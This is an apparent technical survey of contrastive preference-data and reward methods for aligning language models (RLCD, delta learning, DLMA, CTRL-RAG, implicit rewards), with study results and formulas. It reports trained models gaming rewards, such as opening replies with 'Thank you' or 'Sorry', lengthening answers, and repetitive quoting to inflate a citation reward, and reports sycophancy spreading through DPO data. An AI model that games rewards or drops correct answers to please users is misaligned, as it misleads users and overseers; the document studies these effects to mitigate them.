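To widen the contrast, they also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns. In the positive prompt, the earlier replies are therefore described as thoughtless and the next one as thoughtful.

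No step computes a difference score, but the preference model learns one anyway. Suppose someone shuffles a pair and shows it as a and b. With π₊ and π₋ for the probabilities under the two prompts, the chance that a is the one from the positive prompt is

$$\frac{\pi_+(a)\,\pi_-(b)}{\pi_+(a)\,\pi_-(b) + \pi_+(b)\,\pi_-(a)} = \sigma\big(D(a) - D(b)\big),$$

where D is the difference score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. A preference model predicts the same chance as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is its score. Its predictions are therefore best when r equals D, up to a constant for each conversation. If responses A and B from the earlier example, with difference scores of 6 and 1, formed a pair, an ideal preference model would pick A with 99.3% confidence.

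A real preference model is trained on a limited number of pairs, without access to the probabilities. It approximates D with whatever features of the text most easily predict the label, and these may not be the features the designer had in mind.

### Writing the two prompts

Yang and colleagues recommend wording the two prompts similarly while making them differ as much as possible in how strongly they encourage the attribute. When these two rules conflict, they suggest prioritizing similar wording, because even small hints in the prompts produced clear differences after training.

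When the harmlessness descriptions mentioned politeness, the trained model soon began most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", an easy way to raise the reward. Yang and colleagues removed many of these mentions. They also tried descriptions that asked only for harmlessness, and the model often gave replies that were harmless but had nothing to do with the conversation. Most of the descriptions in the main experiment therefore combine several virtues, for example "(harmless, helpful response)" against "(harmful, unhelpful response)".

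*Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents *NEAT*, which takes the opposite approach to wording and uses a paragraph for each prompt. The positive prompt asks for "concise, accurate, and appropriate answers" and tells the model to say when it is unsure. The negative one asks for misleading or harmful answers but doesn't mention length or uncertainty. If the prompt determined the label, responses would be preferred partly for being brief or expressing doubt. However, NEAT scores every response with a separate reward model, and training then favours the high-scoring responses and penalises the worst. The mismatch between the prompts therefore affects which responses are available to rank, while any bias in the ranking comes from the reward model.

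### Clear pairs or borderline ones

Yang and colleagues defend training on pairs with an obvious difference, even though classifiers usually learn most from borderline cases. They argue that borderline pairs help only if their labels are right, which is doubtful in RLAIF, where a judge compares two answers to the same prompt. In one of their examples, a user wants help making a nasty claim about someone, and both answers comply. The judge still favoured one by 0.577 to 0.422, a wider margin than for most of its other pairs.

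An appendix quantifies the argument. Suppose the harmlessness of responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's error on each response has the same standard deviation. RLAIF then labels 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of hard pairs, whose responses differ in harmlessness by at most 0.2. RLCD has no judge, so its accuracy depends on how far apart the two prompts push average harmlessness. With a gap of 3, it labels 57.4% of hard pairs correctly and, under the same assumptions, about 98% of all pairs.

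The gap in the experiments was probably much smaller. In this model, RLCD beats RLAIF on hard pairs only if the gap exceeds about 1.1, which would make about 78% of all labels correct. Yang and colleagues checked the actual labels against a reward model trained on human preferences:

| Share of labels that agree | RLAIF | RLCD |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44% | 54% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46% | 60% |
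| Helpfulness, 7B | 56% | 68% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66% | 74% |

7B and 30B are the sizes, in billions of parameters, of the LLaMA model that produced the data. The reward model's own errors lower all the figures, so the true gap may be larger than the figures show. They support the claim that RLCD's labels are more accurate overall, but the claim about hard pairs remains a theoretical possibility.

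### Results with a small and a larger data model

In every experiment, Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and changed only the model that made the preference data. People compared 200 pairs of final outputs per test on a scale that gives the two methods 9 points in total, so 4.5 each is a tie. The table shows RLCD's score first, against RLAIF and against ordinary fine-tuning on the positive prompt's responses alone:

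| Quality rated | RLAIF, 7B | RLAIF, 30B | Positive only, 7B | Positive only, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 4.71 / 4.29 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 4.80 / 4.20 |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 / 3.12 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 5.73 / 3.27 | 5.72 / 3.28 |
| Story outlines | 5.97 / 3.03 | 4.76 / 4.24 | 5.67 / 3.33 | 5.78 / 3.22 |

The large advantage over RLAIF at 7B nearly disappears at 30B. In GPT-4's comparisons of 1,000 pairs per test, RLAIF even won at 30B on helpfulness (52.2%) and outlines (64.1%).

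A variant of RLCD that has the RLAIF judge relabel the responses from opposing prompts points to the cause. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. At 30B, this fell to 54.6%, and GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the relabelled data in 63.6% of outline comparisons. The 7B model could write a good and a bad response on request but couldn't reliably tell them apart afterwards, while the 30B model could do both. Labelling by prompt is therefore most useful when no competent judge is available, which was more common in 2023 than it is now.

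The value of the negative responses is clearest for helpfulness and outlines. For harmlessness at 7B, people saw no difference between RLCD and training on the positive responses alone, although GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 69.7% of cases. Another test used RLCD's positive prompt to generate both of RLAIF's answers. RLCD still outperformed RLAIF by about as much as before, so the positive prompt alone doesn't explain RLCD's success.

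### Length as a shortcut

After training for helpfulness on preference data from a 7B model, RLCD's model wrote 118 tokens per reply on average, compared with 79 for the untrained model and 35 for RLAIF. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer replies may be more helpful. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the improvement comes from length, using RLCD's helpfulness pairs among other data.

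The chosen response was the longer one in 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. That imbalance is moderate, but the preference model trained on the pairs gave scores that correlated strongly with length. The correlation averaged 0.67 within sets of eight replies to the same message. Reinforcement learning then lengthened replies from 59 to 94 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared replies of similar length before and after training, only 27.2% of the gain in reward remained. The rest came from the shift towards longer replies.

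Singhal and colleagues then replaced the preference model with a reward based only on how close a reply came to 120 tokens. The resulting model beat the starting model in 64% of comparisons by simulated judges, against 63% for the learned reward. The judges may favour long texts, but this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave even longer texts, at 117 tokens, and won only 52%. Training on the length reward without a KL penalty produced replies of 163 tokens and won 51%. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target. Rewarding length may therefore be a partly legitimate way to make replies more helpful. Even so, the learned preference model did no better than a reward based on length alone.

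To remove the length imbalance from the data, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the chosen response was the shorter one as often as the longer one. The correlation with length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62, while the preference model's accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%. On a set of technical questions and answers, the same procedure removed the correlation completely. Perhaps an "unhelpful" prompt produces curt, dismissive responses whose style a preference model associates with brevity even after the lengths are balanced.

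Human labels can produce this bias too. On another question-answering dataset, labelled by humans, the longer response won only 55.7% of pairs, but the correlation was even higher, at 0.72. The direction of the bias depends on the attribute. A preference model trained for harmlessness on Anthropic's human-labelled data slightly favoured shorter replies, presumably because refusals are short.

A fixed penalty per token corrects length bias poorly because reward doesn't rise linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rises steeply with length among short responses, flattens among longer ones and sometimes declines among the longest. They train a small model to predict reward from length alone, then retrain the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with that prediction. Accuracy improves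 when the better response is shorter and falls when it is longer. The better response is longer in 58% of the test pairs, so overall accuracy drops slightly, as expected when the model stops using length as a shortcut.

### Learning from two weak models

A contrast can also come from two models that receive the same prompt. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training a model to prefer weak responses over even weaker ones can improve it, although training it to imitate the weak responses would make it worse. The model learns from the gap in quality, or delta, between the paired responses.

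Their simplest experiment treats the number of bold section headings in a response as its quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally writes 5.9 headings, and all the training responses below have fewer:

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 to 2 (DPO) | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 to 3 (DPO) | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 to another 3 (DPO) | 6.1 |

Imitation pulls the model down towards 3 headings, while training it to prefer 3 headings to 2 pushes it far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word is a heading. This happens because a preference pair indicates which way to change a quality but not how far. That is useful for a quality that can hardly go too far, such as mathematical accuracy, but risky for one that can, such as the number of headings.

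Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to realistic training. Tülu 3 is an openly documented assistant whose preference data came from large models, with GPT-4o as judge. Geng and colleagues replaced all of this with two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B for the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for the rejected ones, and let size decide the label. The table gives average scores on 11 tests:

| Model | Average |
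|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected) | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen) | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B before preference training | 57.2 |
| Trained on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |
| Trained on the original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B has an advantage over the student that the averages don't show. It scores 63.1 on the competition mathematics test MATH, while the student scores 31.2. Training raised the student's score to 42.6, but some of that gain could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B give stronger evidence, because the student still gained 2.1 points even though the better of these models scores 11.4 points lower than the student on average.

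To explain this, Geng and colleagues analysed a much simpler learner, a linear classifier, which represents what it knows as a direction in space. The smaller its angle to the correct direction, the more accurate it is. Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of this angle for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Preferring the stronger teacher's labels moves the student along v, the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker one's. This initially improves the student exactly when

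$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \,\langle e_0, e_v \rangle,$$

where e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student's direction and of v that are unrelated to the correct direction, and the angle brackets measure how far the two point the same way. The left side is the signal from the gap. The right side is the harm done when the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own mistakes. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the signal is about 0.10.

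In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the right side is close to zero. Geng and colleagues prove that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve this student. Real language models aren't random in this way, because they learn from similar data and share many mistakes. A mistake that both teachers make to the same extent cancels in v, but if the stronger teacher makes a mistake more often than the weaker one and the student makes it too, the student's mistake gets worse.

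Some gaps between real models were useless or harmful. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Gains grew with the difference in rating up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. During this training, the student assigned less probability to the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that, when both responses are much better than the student's own, pushing down the rejected one suppresses good behaviour. They leave open what besides its size makes a gap informative.

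### When the gap carries more than quality

Delta learning was soon used in larger training recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the open model of that name to further imitate reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made it worse, but training it to prefer the same texts to much poorer ones gave a useful signal. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing these pairs, whose weaker texts come from Qwen3-0.6B. Instella divides its work among many specialised subnetworks, and DPO at first lowered its accuracy. Switching off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the subnetworks solved this, so the data were evidently not the cause.

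Two fixed models differ in more than quality, however. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well an irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, predicts the label. If the feature occurs in a share p_c of the chosen model's responses and p_r of the rejected model's, guessing from it alone is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

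If 70% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's contain bullet points, guessing which model wrote a response from its bullet points alone is right 70% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change this, because the bias is as consistent as the difference in quality. The formula also applies to one model under two prompts, but habits the model shows under both prompts cancel out.

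In Curci and colleagues' data, Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. Formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses to school mathematics problems for one pair of models. Students trained on data from a single pair of models learned to distinguish chosen from rejected responses about 27 percentage points more accurately than those trained on data from many models and a judge, but did worse on tests. OLMo2-1B gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost 0.1 on average from single-pair data.

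That contradicts Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of the judged data with OLMo-2-7B as the student. The two studies used different students, generating models and tests, so the cause of the disagreement isn't clear. Curci and colleagues also didn't remove the stylistic features to see whether results improved. They spread the writing across nine models of varying strength, still without a judge. This raised the average gain for three of four students, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B, but the judged data still produced much larger gains.

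A gap can also transmit a trait that no single pair displays. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects (e.g. "Are you sure?"). For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Almost half of the DPO data were delta pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

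The pairs appear harmless. Only 11 examples in the dataset contain a factual correction by the user, and chosen responses agree with users no more often than rejected ones do. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Imitating the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so most of the effect depends on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

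Blank and colleagues couldn't trace the sycophancy to a small set of examples that could be removed. In one attempt, they measured how much a system prompt describing sycophancy changed a model's log-probability for each response, then selected the 25,000 pairs in which the prompt most favoured the chosen response. Students trained on these pairs were at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than students trained on random ones. The trait apparently lies in many tiny differences, and the most practical remedy they suggest is to choose teachers that are about equally sycophantic.

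*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for giving an assistant a personality, using preference pairs whose two responses come from different prompts and different models. The method starts with about ten first-person statements written for each of 11 characters, such as humorous, loving or malicious. GLM 4.5 Air receives the statements in its system prompt and writes the chosen responses. The student model, for example Llama 3.1 8B, writes the rejected ones without the statements. After DPO on these pairs, the student trains further on its own reflections and conversations in character. The finished models kept their character under adversarial prompts better than models that only had a system prompt or activation steering, with little or no loss on standard tests.

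GLM wrote the chosen responses and the student wrote the rejected ones, so the two sets differ in every habit that distinguishes the models, as well as in character. The average correlation between three student models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as convergence on the intended characters. Some of it could be convergence on GLM, which wrote the chosen responses for all three students and also judged which traits they displayed. If GLM also wrote the rejected responses, without the character statements, its general habits would appear in both sets and largely cancel.

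## Rewarding a whole response by its probability gap

RLCD marks the negative prompt's response as the worse one even when it is better. In one pair published by Liu and colleagues, the user asked for the easiest way to make someone cry. The model suggested telling the person you never loved them under the positive prompt, and cutting onions under the negative one. Their method, DLMA (Direct Large Model Alignment), scores each pair to catch such cases.

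### From a score to a training margin

For a question q, let a₁ be the response from the positive prompt p₊ and a₂ the response from the negative prompt p₋. The score of the pair is

$$R = \log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)},$$

which is the difference score of a₁ minus that of a₂. A positive R supports the label and a negative one speaks against it. The onion pair has a score of −6.0.

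The justification relies on the hypothesis that a token's log-ratio can match the improvement in reward that the token brings. If so, the log-ratios of a response's tokens add up to the response's reward minus the reward of an empty response. The empty response's reward is the same for a₁ and a₂, so it cancels out of R. The algebra works, but it only extends to the whole response what was already assumed for each token.

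Ordinary DPO trains a model to prefer a₁ to a₂ without specifying by how much. DLMA adds the score to the loss as a margin:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, G - \beta_1\, \text{clamp}(R, -40, 40)\Big), \qquad G = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(a_2 \mid q)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1 \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2 \mid q)}.$$

G measures how far training has already shifted the model from a₂ towards a₁, and it starts at zero. The clamp replaces scores beyond ±40 with the nearest limit. With the published settings of β = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.2, the formula gives these values:

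| Score R | Initial push towards a₁ (maximum 1) | G at which the push falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.02 | −40 |
| −6 (onions) | 0.23 | −12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.998 | 60 |
| 50 (clamped to 40) | 0.9997 | 80 |

A high score makes training push hard for a long time, while a strongly negative score leaves the pair with almost no effect. But the score never reverses the direction of the push, so the model still learns to prefer the cruel answer over the one about onions, only more weakly.

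In the main text, Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with two "As an AI" prompts, but their main experiments used RLCD's short descriptions, such as "(law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response)" against "(illegal, unethical, toxic response)". They report similar effects with longer prompts. However, some of their examples seem to come from the "As an AI" prompts and show a weakness of those prompts. One rejected response advises spreading rumours to break up a marriage, after announcing that "as an AI I am able to generate content". This nearly repeats the negative prompt, so some of the pair's score of 29.9 probably comes from the repeated wording rather than the bad advice.

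### The model's own text and other people's

Liu and colleagues compared the sign of R with GPT-4's choice between the two responses. They did this for pairs that the model had generated under opposing prompts and for pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, an existing safety dataset. As an alternative, they asked the model for a verdict in words. The table shows agreement with GPT-4 in percent:

| Evaluator | Self-generated pairs | Existing dataset |
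|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, verdict in words | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, verdict in words | 56.5 | 55.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, verdict in words | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, probability gap | 77.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, probability gap | 81.6 | 54.4 |

The smallest (7B) model's probabilities are more accurate than the 70B model's verdicts on self-generated pairs, but barely better than chance on the existing dataset. The pattern is the same with human labels, which agree with the 7B model's gap on 79.4% of self-generated pairs and 51.0% of existing pairs. The existing pairs don't seem to be harder in general, because the 70B model's verdicts are equally accurate on both sets.

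The appendix's explanation is that responses from other sources differ in many ways besides harmlessness, so it is hard to find two prompts that isolate harmlessness. A model's own responses are similar in most other respects. This is plausible, although a feature can distort the score only if the two prompts favour it unequally.

Under the Bayes reading, the score is evidence about which prompt produced a text. In self-generated pairs, each prompt produced one response, and R mostly identifies which is which. The 77.4% may therefore largely reflect how often GPT-4 prefers the positive prompt's response. RLCD's labels would match that rate without any scoring, but the comparison doesn't include them as a baseline. When text comes from elsewhere, neither prompt produced it, and R adds up hundreds of small preferences about wording that may have little to do with harm.

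Another test shows that the score does more than recover the prompt. Liu and colleagues had the model answer each question twice under the same prompt, which leaves no hidden label to recover, and then scored the answers with the opposing prompts. GPT-4's preference still rose with the score, but on the existing dataset it stayed about the same at every score. Although the Bayes reading strictly requires the text to come from one of the two opposing prompts, the text apparently only has to be the kind the model would write.

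Even on suitable text, a small score is a poor indicator of which response is better. For the PKU-SafeRLHF questions, GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's response in only 35% of opposing-prompt pairs when R was between 0 and 10, compared with 80% when R was above 30. This supports using the size of the score in training, not just its sign.

### How much the score contributes

In the main tests, GPT-4 compared the trained 7B model's answers with those of alternatives. These are the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, in percent, with ties making up the rest:

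| DLMA compared with | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before this training | 55 | 8 |
| The same model given the positive prompt | 47 | 18 |
| RLCD | 43 | 25 |
| DLMA with both responses from one prompt | 53 | 24 |
| DLMA without the score | 30 | 17 |
| DPO on human preferences | 45 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning on human preferences | 40 | 38 |

Generating the responses from opposing prompts matters more than scoring them. The variant without opposing prompts loses by 29 points, and the variant without the score loses by 13. Some of those 13 points may come from having any margin, rather than from the score itself, since most scores are positive and so make training push harder on most pairs. A constant margin would separate the two effects, but the ablations don't include one.

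The trained model also beats the original model with the positive prompt, so it has learned more than to behave as if that prompt were always there. Training on a difference can take a model beyond what the positive prompt alone produces, as guidance does in image generation. Repeating the whole procedure helped less each time. The second round beat the first by 33% to 23%, and the third beat the second by 21% to 18%.

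GPT-4 is the main evaluator. It agreed with people on 85.2% of pairs from the existing dataset and 87.4% of 1,000 self-generated pairs, but people did not compare the trained models. GPT-4 was also told to rate the "level of detail", which could favour longer answers. A separate model that rates harmfulness gives some independent support. The average harmfulness score it assigned fell from 6.28 before training to 1.92 with DLMA and to 3.32 with RLCD.

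### With and without a key document

The negative branch can also receive the same request with something missing. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches for documents relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. Models sometimes ignore the documents and answer from memory. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward a response for depending on them:

$$E(y) = \log \pi(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log \pi(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\}).$$

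D contains all retrieved documents, and D⁺ contains those already marked as supporting the answer. The program removes each supporting document in turn and keeps the removal that makes the response least probable. E(y) measures how much the most important supporting document raises the response's probability, so a correct answer that the model was already likely to give without that document earns little reward.

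Quoting the document yields a high reward because its exact words are probable with the document and improbable without it. Since E is a sum over tokens, a model can raise it by quoting at length and repeating itself. When Tan and colleagues used E without a length correction, responses became repetitive and soon reached the maximum length. Dividing E by the number of tokens T stopped responses from growing but also hindered learning. When they divided by √T instead, responses grew at first and then levelled off in length.

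The length correction determines how much another token must add to E to raise the reward. Suppose a 100-token response has E = 50, or 0.5 per token. Without a correction, the token can add any amount above zero. Dividing by T raises the threshold to the current average of 0.5, which discourages almost any elaboration. Dividing by √T sets it at half the average, or 0.25.

A repeated citation also earns less than its first appearance. Both branches have the first citation in context when they predict the second, so the document adds little. This explains the difference better than the division by √T, which Tan and colleagues suggest as the cause, because that division scales every token in a response equally. Each repeat still earns a small gain, and without a length correction nothing penalizes further repeats.

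The final reward is E/√T if E exceeds a threshold of 1, and zero otherwise. More than 95% of responses below the threshold contained nothing from the supporting documents. In one ablation, the threshold raised average accuracy from 81.8% to 82.3%.

The reward still favours answers that faithfully repeat a document's mistake. Tan and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying it by a correctness check, which gives wrong answers nothing. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO and tested each with and without written reasoning. The table shows average accuracy over seven question-answering tests:

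| Model | Before RL | Correctness reward | Probability gap | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| 8B, no reasoning | 72.0 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| 30B, reasoning | 80.3 | 83.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| 30B, no reasoning | 77.6 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

The probability gap does at least as well as the correctness reward on average, even though computing it doesn't involve checking the answer. On PRGB, a test of faithfulness that prevents the model from answering from memory, its advantage over the correctness reward ranged from 0 to 3.6 points.

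Both branches run on the model being trained, so the evaluator changes along with the policy. Early in training, the probability of responses given the documents rose, but it soon levelled off. Their probability without the key document kept falling, so the gap's later growth came mostly from the negative branch. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the model relying less on memory. In support of this interpretation, accuracy without documents barely changed during training, while the benefit from having them grew by 6 points.

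They also had to drop the KL penalty, because training collapsed within 20 steps at all four penalty strengths they tried. They blame a conflict between the penalty and a reward that makes responses more probable. But any reward pulls the policy away from the reference model, so this doesn't explain why the KL penalty, a common safeguard, failed here.

### Two models instead of two prompts

DPO leads to a similar gap between two models that receive the same prompt. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises a reward r with a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible policy is then the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), which means that

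$$r(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The right side is the *implicit reward*. Anyone with copies of a model from before and after such training can compute it for any text, without access to the reward used in training.

The difference between two prompts measures how an instruction changes one model's behaviour, while the difference between two models measures what training changed. Knowledge and habits that training left unchanged cancel out, which removes the problem of prompts echoing in the responses. But every side effect of training remains, so if training made the model wordier as well as more accurate, the implicit reward also favours wordiness.

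In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this to transfer what a small model has learned to larger models. They reward the larger model at each token with the log-ratio between the probabilities a 1.5-billion-parameter model assigns before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. One 7-billion-parameter student already scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, above the trained small model's 51.3%. Imitating the small model lowered the student's score to about 50%, while training on the log-ratio raised it to 63.1%. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs.

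The reward is reliable only on text that the two small models would plausibly write, for the same reason that contrastive decoding needs its plausibility constraint. Feng and colleagues found that a higher reward didn't reliably go with better test results. Training one student on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved it further in the rewarded direction than training on responses of up to 2,000, but its accuracy was lower (45.6% against 48.8%). They suspect that the late parts of long responses were too unlike what the small models would write. DLMA's failure on outside text may have a similar cause.

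### Contrastive decoding as a search for implicit reward

Token by token, the implicit reward is the quantity that contrastive decoding uses to choose words. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) makes the connection explicit. Its decoder scores each plausible token v by

$$(1-\alpha) \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)} + \alpha \log \pi(v),$$

where π is a small model after preference training and π_ref is the same model before it. At α = 1 the contrast disappears, and at α = 0 only the implicit reward counts.

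The paper's proof that more contrast raises the expected implicit reward mistakenly replaces π^α with π. With the correct exponent, the claim can fail for random sampling. It does hold for each token under greedy decoding, which the experiments used, because giving the implicit reward more weight never leads to choosing a token with a lower implicit reward.

More implicit reward did not always mean better text. As α fell from 1 to 0, the implicit reward rose steadily, but the score from a separately trained reward model rose only until α reached about 0.5 and then stayed roughly level. Response length hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the improvement in score.

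The method then trains a larger model on the contrastive responses, first by imitation and then with DPO, using the larger model's own responses as the rejected ones. With Qwen2.5-3B as the small model and Qwen2.5-7B as the large one, the average win rate on two chat benchmarks rose from 35.2% to 48.0% after imitation and to 52.7% after DPO. Imitating the small model's ordinary responses raised it only to 35.9%. The gain was similar when the small model came from the Llama family, and the ranking of methods stayed the same when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge.

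These gains are for chat, where judges decide the score. On most tests with fixed answers, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, the final model scored within half a point of where it started. The contrast seems to pass on the small model's preferences, with little effect on the large model's knowledge.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

An *explicit* reward model adds a small output layer to a language model and reads the reward from its final activations. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit versions of six models on the same preferences. The table shows how often each version ranked unseen pairs correctly, in percent:

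| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit version does much worse when the subject stays the same but the wording changes. In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both versions ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit version was still perfect, while the implicit one was right only 2% of the time, far below chance.

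The cause resembles the surface form competition that Holtzman and colleagues described. Probabilities sum to one, so when training makes "Yes" more probable at the start of a reply, other openings must become less probable. "Sure" may lose the most because the model also assigns it a high probability there. The implicit reward of a reply that begins with "Sure" then falls, even though the reply means the same as one that begins with "Yes". An explicit reward model avoids this competition because it computes its score from activations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

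Razin and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the gap. The first was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once, and the implicit version was 99.3% accurate on new examples but could not produce a single correct route. The second was that subtracting the reference model causes the gap. Removing the reference model from the formula didn't close it, so the subtraction neither causes nor removes the sensitivity to wording.

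The results for mathematics and code after chat training show that the implicit version isn't always worse, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Their explanation also concerns log-ratios that come from training on preferences. DLMA's score involves no such training, so the same competition can't cause its failure on outside text.

A model trained with DPO can inherit these weaknesses. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DPO does worse when its preference data cover too little or differ from what the model writes. Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model does better because the reward model scores fresh responses during training. In one of the paper's comparisons, it won 42% of cases and DPO won 30%. Changes to DPO can also affect the implicit reward. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested several variants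 on datasets not used in training, and DPO+SFT and DPOP lost more accuracy than the others.

Applying an implicit reward to unfinished text creates a further problem. Some methods train the log-ratio to predict whether a complete response is correct, then use its running total to judge an unfinished one. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that this training constrains only the final total. Two models could therefore give every finished response the same total and still assign the credit to different tokens.

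## Assigning credit to single tokens with two prompts

A verifier, a program that checks final answers, also doesn't identify which tokens deserve the credit. Suppose a model writes a 2,000-token solution that is correct except for one line, where it computes 7 × 8 as 54. The verifier rejects the answer, GRPO gives the rollout a negative advantage, and training makes all 2,000 tokens less probable. If another rollout takes the same steps without the error, training makes those steps more probable again. It takes many such rollouts for the correct steps to become more probable overall.

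Using two prompts makes it possible to assign different credit to each token with little extra compute. The model only has to score the existing rollout again with something added to the prompt. The difference between a token's two scores can then adjust that token's advantage.

### What a shown solution changes

*On-policy self-distillation* adds a correct solution s to the prompt. Each token of the rollout gets the difference

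$$d_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The positive branch's prompt includes the solution, while the negative branch's contains only the question. Adding the solution should make "54" far less probable but hardly change the probabilities of the sound steps. The original method, OPSD, trains the model to match the positive branch's predictions at every position. A later method, RLSD, keeps the verifier's advantage and uses d_t only to make it larger or smaller. If showing a solution had the same effect as conditioning on success, d_t would measure how a token changes the chance of success, by the Bayes argument given earlier.

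But a solution in the prompt also changes how the model writes. Pan and colleagues sorted tokens into task tokens (digits, operators, mathematical terms) and style tokens (punctuation, function words, and markers such as "wait" and "therefore"). The mean absolute value of d_t was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens. A model that has the solution writes more briefly and assertively, so training on d_t largely teaches that style.

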